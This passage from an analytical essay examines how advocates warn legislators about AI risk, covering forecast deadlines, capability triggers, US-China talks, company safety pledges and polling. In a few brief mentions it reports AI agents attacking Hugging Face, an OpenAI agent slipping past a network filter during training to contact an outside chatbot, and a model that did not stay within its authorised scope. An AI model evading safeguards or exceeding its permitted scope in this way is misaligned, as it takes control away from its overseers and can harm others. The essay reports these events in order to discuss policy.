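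On the scale of outcomes, the institute reached the level of funding renewed by a government of another party, which is further than any of the American bills has got. This happened before most of ControlAI's briefings and before the break-in at Hugging Face. No law protects the institute, so a later government could shrink or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

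## Do deadlines, national interest and promises of control work for AI risk?

People who warn legislatures about AI disagree about whether the danger is distant. Some harms have already happened, including a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition and the attack on Hugging Face. A catastrophic loss of control has not happened, and experts dispute how likely it is. Some think systems powerful enough to cause one could exist within a few years, while others think they are decades away.

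If the shorter forecasts are right, legislators have less reason to delay than they do with floods. A senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so a harm in 2030 would occur during that term. But those forecasts leave much less time for the slow, steady work that suited Dutch dykes.

### Forecasts used as deadlines

AI risk has no fixed date, as the year 2000 problem did, so advocates use dates from forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in April 2026. In June the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Metaculus, a website, pools its users' predictions. The table gives the middle estimates, meaning that each forecaster or group thinks the event is about as likely to come before the date as after it.

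| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
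| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

None of these is the date of a catastrophe. They also refer to different events, which explains part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a top professional in every job that is mainly non-physical. Its experts' 2050 also assumes that such AI arrives this century, to which they gave a median chance of 80%. The chance of it arriving by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (In another report that year, the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.)

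A legislator who hears only "2028" or only "2050" learns very little. An advocate could show a committee the whole table, but a member who wants to wait will cite the bottom row to justify the delay.

### "Maybe a year"

On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders convened for both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other speakers were to include the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) adds that he called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters afterwards, "We need to slow down."

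Hinton gave a deadline for action, which is more useful than a predicted date for disaster. He also said that researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years and that many now expect it in only a few. His deadline makes sense if, for example, superintelligence is three years away and safeguards take two years to pass and put into practice. But he is not quoted as giving either figure, so a member who doubted the deadline had nothing to check.

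The distinction was also easy to lose. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish newspaper's account, first reports correctly that Hinton meant the time left for safeguards, but then runs two of his remarks together so that he seems to predict superintelligence itself in "maybe a year". Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* at least kept "maybe" in its headline.

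If Congress has passed no law by late 2027 and nothing terrible has happened, Hinton might still be right, because nobody can see the moment when safeguards stop being possible. Members who doubted him will probably treat his warning as a false alarm anyway, and those who believed him will have reason to think it is too late for safeguards. As with any missed date, the damage to his credibility should depend on how confident he was, so his "maybe" will protect him only if people remember it.

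Some politicians have set even shorter deadlines. In late November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying "it can't wait until 2027". That left Congress less than six weeks to act. Her party would not control either chamber until January, so Congress was almost certain to miss the deadline, and her audience could learn nothing about the danger from that.

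### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how companies might automate AI research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everybody. The title made 2027 sound like a prediction, though Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 when the scenario came out.

In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to 49, ending around May 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario has progress speeding up as AI takes over the research. The team had by then moved its forecasts later, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier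 again. Kokotajlo's estimate for the AI programmer went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing detailed predictions and then checking them, although independent checks would be more convincing. Pension forecasters keep people's trust in a similar way, by revising their dates every year. But few legislators will read the revisions, and if 2028 begins without the predicted events, everyone who remembers the title will know that its year was wrong.

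### Could triggers replace dates?

A legislature could set a capability trigger instead of a date. For example, a law could impose stricter rules on a developer once one of its models passed a test of whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. Members who expect that in 2028 and members who expect it in 2050 could vote for the same law, since the second group would not expect the stricter rules to apply for decades.

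The trigger would have to come early, as it does with a rising sea. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability doubles every six months and a regulator needs two years to hire staff and write its rules. The ability would double four times in those two years, so the trigger would have to be set at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every four months, the trigger would have to be set at one sixty-fourth. At such low levels, opponents could fairly say that the model had done nothing alarming yet.

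It may also be hard to find something reliable to measure. A House of Lords committee thought catastrophic risks from AI were less likely than near-term ones but noted the lack of early-warning indicators, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

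A simpler trigger is a model's release, which a company cannot hide and nobody has to forecast or measure. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill from early December 2026, developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model, so a check at release would have come too late.

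### A race, or a shared danger?

American politicians were describing AI as a contest with China well before ChatGPT. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, who also worked on the email experiment with state legislators, collected all 1,477 posts about AI that members of Congress made on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He searched them for words linked to three frames: innovation, ethics and geopolitical competition.

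| Frame | Posts by members, 2017 to 2019 | Change in its share of AI posts | Extra posts by members when the public posted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | Fairly steady, at 20% to 50% | 20% (p = 0.015) |
| Ethics | 413 | From about 0% to about 50% | 13% (p = 0.149) |
| Competition | 187 | From about 0% to about 25% | 4% (p = 0.733) |

The last column compares members' posts with nearly 5 million posts by the public. In weeks when the public posted much more about innovation than usual (by one standard deviation), members posted about 20% more about it. There was no detectable response in members' posts about competition. Schiff suggests that they may have relied on military and foreign policy experts instead. If so, advocates who want to change how Congress thinks about China would do better to talk to those experts than to run a public campaign.

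The study cannot prove who influenced whom, since a news story could prompt both groups to post. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are not typical voters, and posting about ethics takes little effort. *Looking through a policy window*, a related study of federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics had won much attention, but the government had added their concerns to a strategy still built around economic and geopolitical goals.

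Politicians have since used national security to support opposite policies. At the start of a Senate hearing on winning the AI race in May 2025, Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China through faster innovation, not European-style regulation. The next month, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat on the committee, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats facing the country and asked what would happen if China, Russia or the United States lost control of its own systems.

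Cruz and Tokuda both talked about protecting the country but feared different things. Cruz's argument relies on the assumption that the danger depends on who builds the technology first, while Tokuda was worried about a system that nobody controls. Some invented figures show how both could reason carefully and still disagree. Suppose racing would cut the chance of China taking the lead from 50% to 30%, but raise the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 5% to 8%. Racing then makes sense only if losing control would be less than about seven times as bad as China taking the lead (20 ÷ 3). Someone who thinks losing control could mean extinction will want to slow down, while someone who doubts that racing adds to that danger will see no reason to.

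Congress has so far found it easier to agree about China than about AI risk. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain sales of advanced chips to China. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, contrasts it with the revised FRONTIER Act, which was still an outline in late November. An advocate who opens with China can therefore expect a friendly hearing, but the resulting law may be about chips rather than safety. Such a law might help with safety by slowing China down, but it might also convince American companies that they have a lead to protect.

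### Talking to the rival

The government that wants to win the race has also started talking to China about shared dangers. In late September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would begin a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents.

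The White House called its talks with China a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The name therefore does not mean that the two sides agreed to discuss superintelligence as researchers use the word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and China's has almost the same wording but says "AI" throughout. An American legislator who hears the name could easily think that the government has begun negotiating over the most extreme risk.

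Few details of the channel were public when the talks came due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A more basic problem is that the U.S. government may not hear of an incident it would need to warn China about. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

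When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, so the only public evidence is what the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television channel (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The agreement is a start, and Nunn-Lugar also began with officials who were used to being enemies. But Nunn-Lugar had a budget and inspections within a few years, and the AI talks have neither so far.

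### What companies and governments have promised

Legislators hear many assurances that somebody has AI under control. The table shows what four of these assurances depend on and who would notice if they failed.

| Assurance | What it depends on | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | The company's own tests and safeguards | Mainly the company |
| White House accord | Companies keeping a voluntary promise | Auditors whom the companies hire |
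| US-China incident channel | Each government learning about incidents and choosing to report them | Not publicly known |
| Trump and Xi on military AI | Commanders keeping people involved | Nobody specified in public |

Anthropic's safety policy used to promise that the company would pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with what its models could do. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

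A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But the promise used to depend on Anthropic's safeguards, which outsiders could at least ask about, and it now also depends on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is. A legislator who had relied on the pledge as a reason not to regulate lost that reason without having any say.

Companies did pause some work that year, though. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI then paused more of its work. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model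 after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also gave up the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

People who favour voluntary control can fairly call this evidence that companies will give up time and money for safety. It is also evidence that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that the new ones failed again about three weeks after the largest run resumed. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Those decisions may have been good, but a legislature could not have predicted them from the companies' published policies.

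The White House accord of September 2026 added outside auditors to these arrangements. The heads of six companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, signed it. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Lee and Hedlin note that it does not require companies to report safety problems to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on the accord, but it is not a regulator.

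The force has at least set a date for some of the work. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That is a better deadline than Hinton's year because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. The auditors' independence will be harder to judge, since the companies choose and pay them.

Government testers would be less dependent on the companies, but they need money. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. (The British institute also tests American models, so Congress is in effect relying on another country's budget.)

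Trump's own reassurances are harder to test. In November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", and added, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." This was better than the promise that British beef was safe, because he admitted there was a danger. But he didn't say who must watch or what they should look for.

### What warnings about AI do to the public

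Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that the warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

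The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the third study, which was larger.

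That is fairly strong evidence against the distraction argument, at least for people who read a few headlines once. But a legislature has limited hours, so a committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend the same day on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. In the experiments, people in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

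Advocates who want to mobilise voters may therefore do better with more immediate concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from 18, and asked which in each set was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children did well most consistently. Extinction came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

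This method can only rank messages against each other, so the extinction messages might still have persuaded people, but less than the others did. The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns. They did not check whether anybody signed a petition or called a representative. Jobs was the winning theme, and people in the focus groups cared a great deal about it, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason for political action.

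Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for laws against the larger risks. That could happen, but a legislature that hears from worried parents is likely to pass a law about chatbots and children. Such a law would be worth having, though it would not address loss of control.

Believing in the danger does not make people treat it as a priority either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

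One explanation, from the extended parallel process model, is that people who feel helpless stop thinking about a threat. Another is that many of them did not mean their answers seriously. The second seems at least as plausible, since few people who expected extinction would rank it below petrol prices. Polls about remedies have a similar weakness. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but almost anybody would want one if nobody mentioned the drawbacks. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation.

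If helplessness is part of the problem, an advocate should explain what people can do. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to stress that humans design and run AI at every stage, so that the public can see how to influence it. The advice is based on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It is in tension with ControlAI's line that AI is "grown, not built", which stresses how little developers understand. Both points are true, and a legislator probably needs ControlAI's point to see the danger and the institute's to believe that a law could help. But the institute was studying discrimination and social justice, and nobody has shown that its advice works for catastrophe.

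Blunt warnings can move an audience that has chosen to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. But only 89 people completed the same survey before and after, there was no control group, and an audience that starts at 50% is very different from a budget committee. In a small pilot by Wilson, 52% of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. That study has the same weaknesses, and its question was more likely to show an effect because it asked people to report their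 own change of mind.

A newer method makes a risk feel close without claiming it is near. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives as if some policy risk had come true. Writing these stories made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in an experiment on science funding (1,007 people) and 0.38 in one on satellite hacking (894 people).

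Nobody has yet tried this method on the risk of losing control of AI, and people can feel closer to a risk without wanting to pay for protection. The method also raises an ethical concern, because a person who has just written about their own ruined life may feel that the harm is likely without having learned anything about its probability. Anyone who uses the method on legislators should also tell them the probability.

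### Should advocates quote a probability of extinction?

That is difficult when nobody agrees on the probability. A legislator might hear three figures for the chance of extinction from AI that in fact measure different things. AI researchers' 5% is the median answer in a survey that asked about human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction. Amodei's 25% is the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", which could mean several things short of extinction. A Harvard audience's 70% assumes that nobody restrains AI development, and includes humanity losing most of its power.

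In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They considered three ways of making such estimates. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no accepted theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. The third is personal judgement, but being good at predicting elections does not show that a forecaster can predict something that has never happened.

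They also worry about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build should be able to justify the restriction to those who disagree, and an expert's guess expressed as a percentage is a weak justification. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

The best reply is that legislators cannot avoid judging the probability, even if they never write it down. Rejecting a safety law implies that the risk is too small to justify the cost. *Big bang, low bar* makes a related argument against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of extinction "fearmongering". The worse a disaster would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics who call extinction speculative therefore still need to show that it is extremely improbable, which is also hard to do without data.

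That argument is correct but incomplete, and it makes the unreliability of the probability estimates more important. If there is a one in a million chance of AI killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is 8 million. The two figures would justify very different laws, and no existing method can reliably tell which is closer to the truth. An advocate who relies on a guessed probability can therefore justify almost any law.

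Quoting numbers still has one advantage, because people interpret words such as "serious risk" even more loosely. It seems reasonable for an advocate to give a probability as one person's judgement, say exactly what it is the probability of, and mention experts whose figures are much lower. Quoting Amodei's 25% as though somebody had measured it is misleading. A measure such as compulsory incident reports is worth having whether the risk is 1% or 25%, so its supporters may not need a number, but supporters of a permanent ban probably do.

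### If you think the danger is near

The Delta Committee could honestly tell the Dutch that the threat was not acute but the work was urgent. Hinton thinks AI may be out of control within a few years, so he could not say the same about it without hiding what he believes.

There is still a case for warning about AI without causing alarm. Fear beyond a moderate level does not seem to persuade people further, and a speaker who sounds frightened is easier to dismiss. If an alarming forecast turns out to be wrong, both the speaker and the next person who warns about AI will lose credibility. Emergency language also encourages emergency measures, and a hurried law could ban the wrong thing or expire as soon as the public loses interest.

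But people also judge how serious a risk is by the speaker's tone. A scientist who privately expects disaster by 2030 but talks only about audits and transparency will leave legislators thinking that the problem can wait. They may later feel deceived, as the British did over the safety of beef. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are. If someone in his position believes that, legislators ought to know.

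Tone and content are partly separate, though. An advocate can say calmly, "I think we may lose control of these systems within five years, and many of my colleagues think I'm wrong." That gives the full warning and tells the committee about the disagreement before an opponent does. The advocate can then ask for something that members who think the danger is further off would also support, such as independent tests before a company trains its next model.

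Measures that everybody can support may be too weak if the advocate is right. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years has little use for a register of auditors that opens in 2029. At some point they have to ask for stronger measures and accept that these will sound alarmist to anyone who does not share the forecast.
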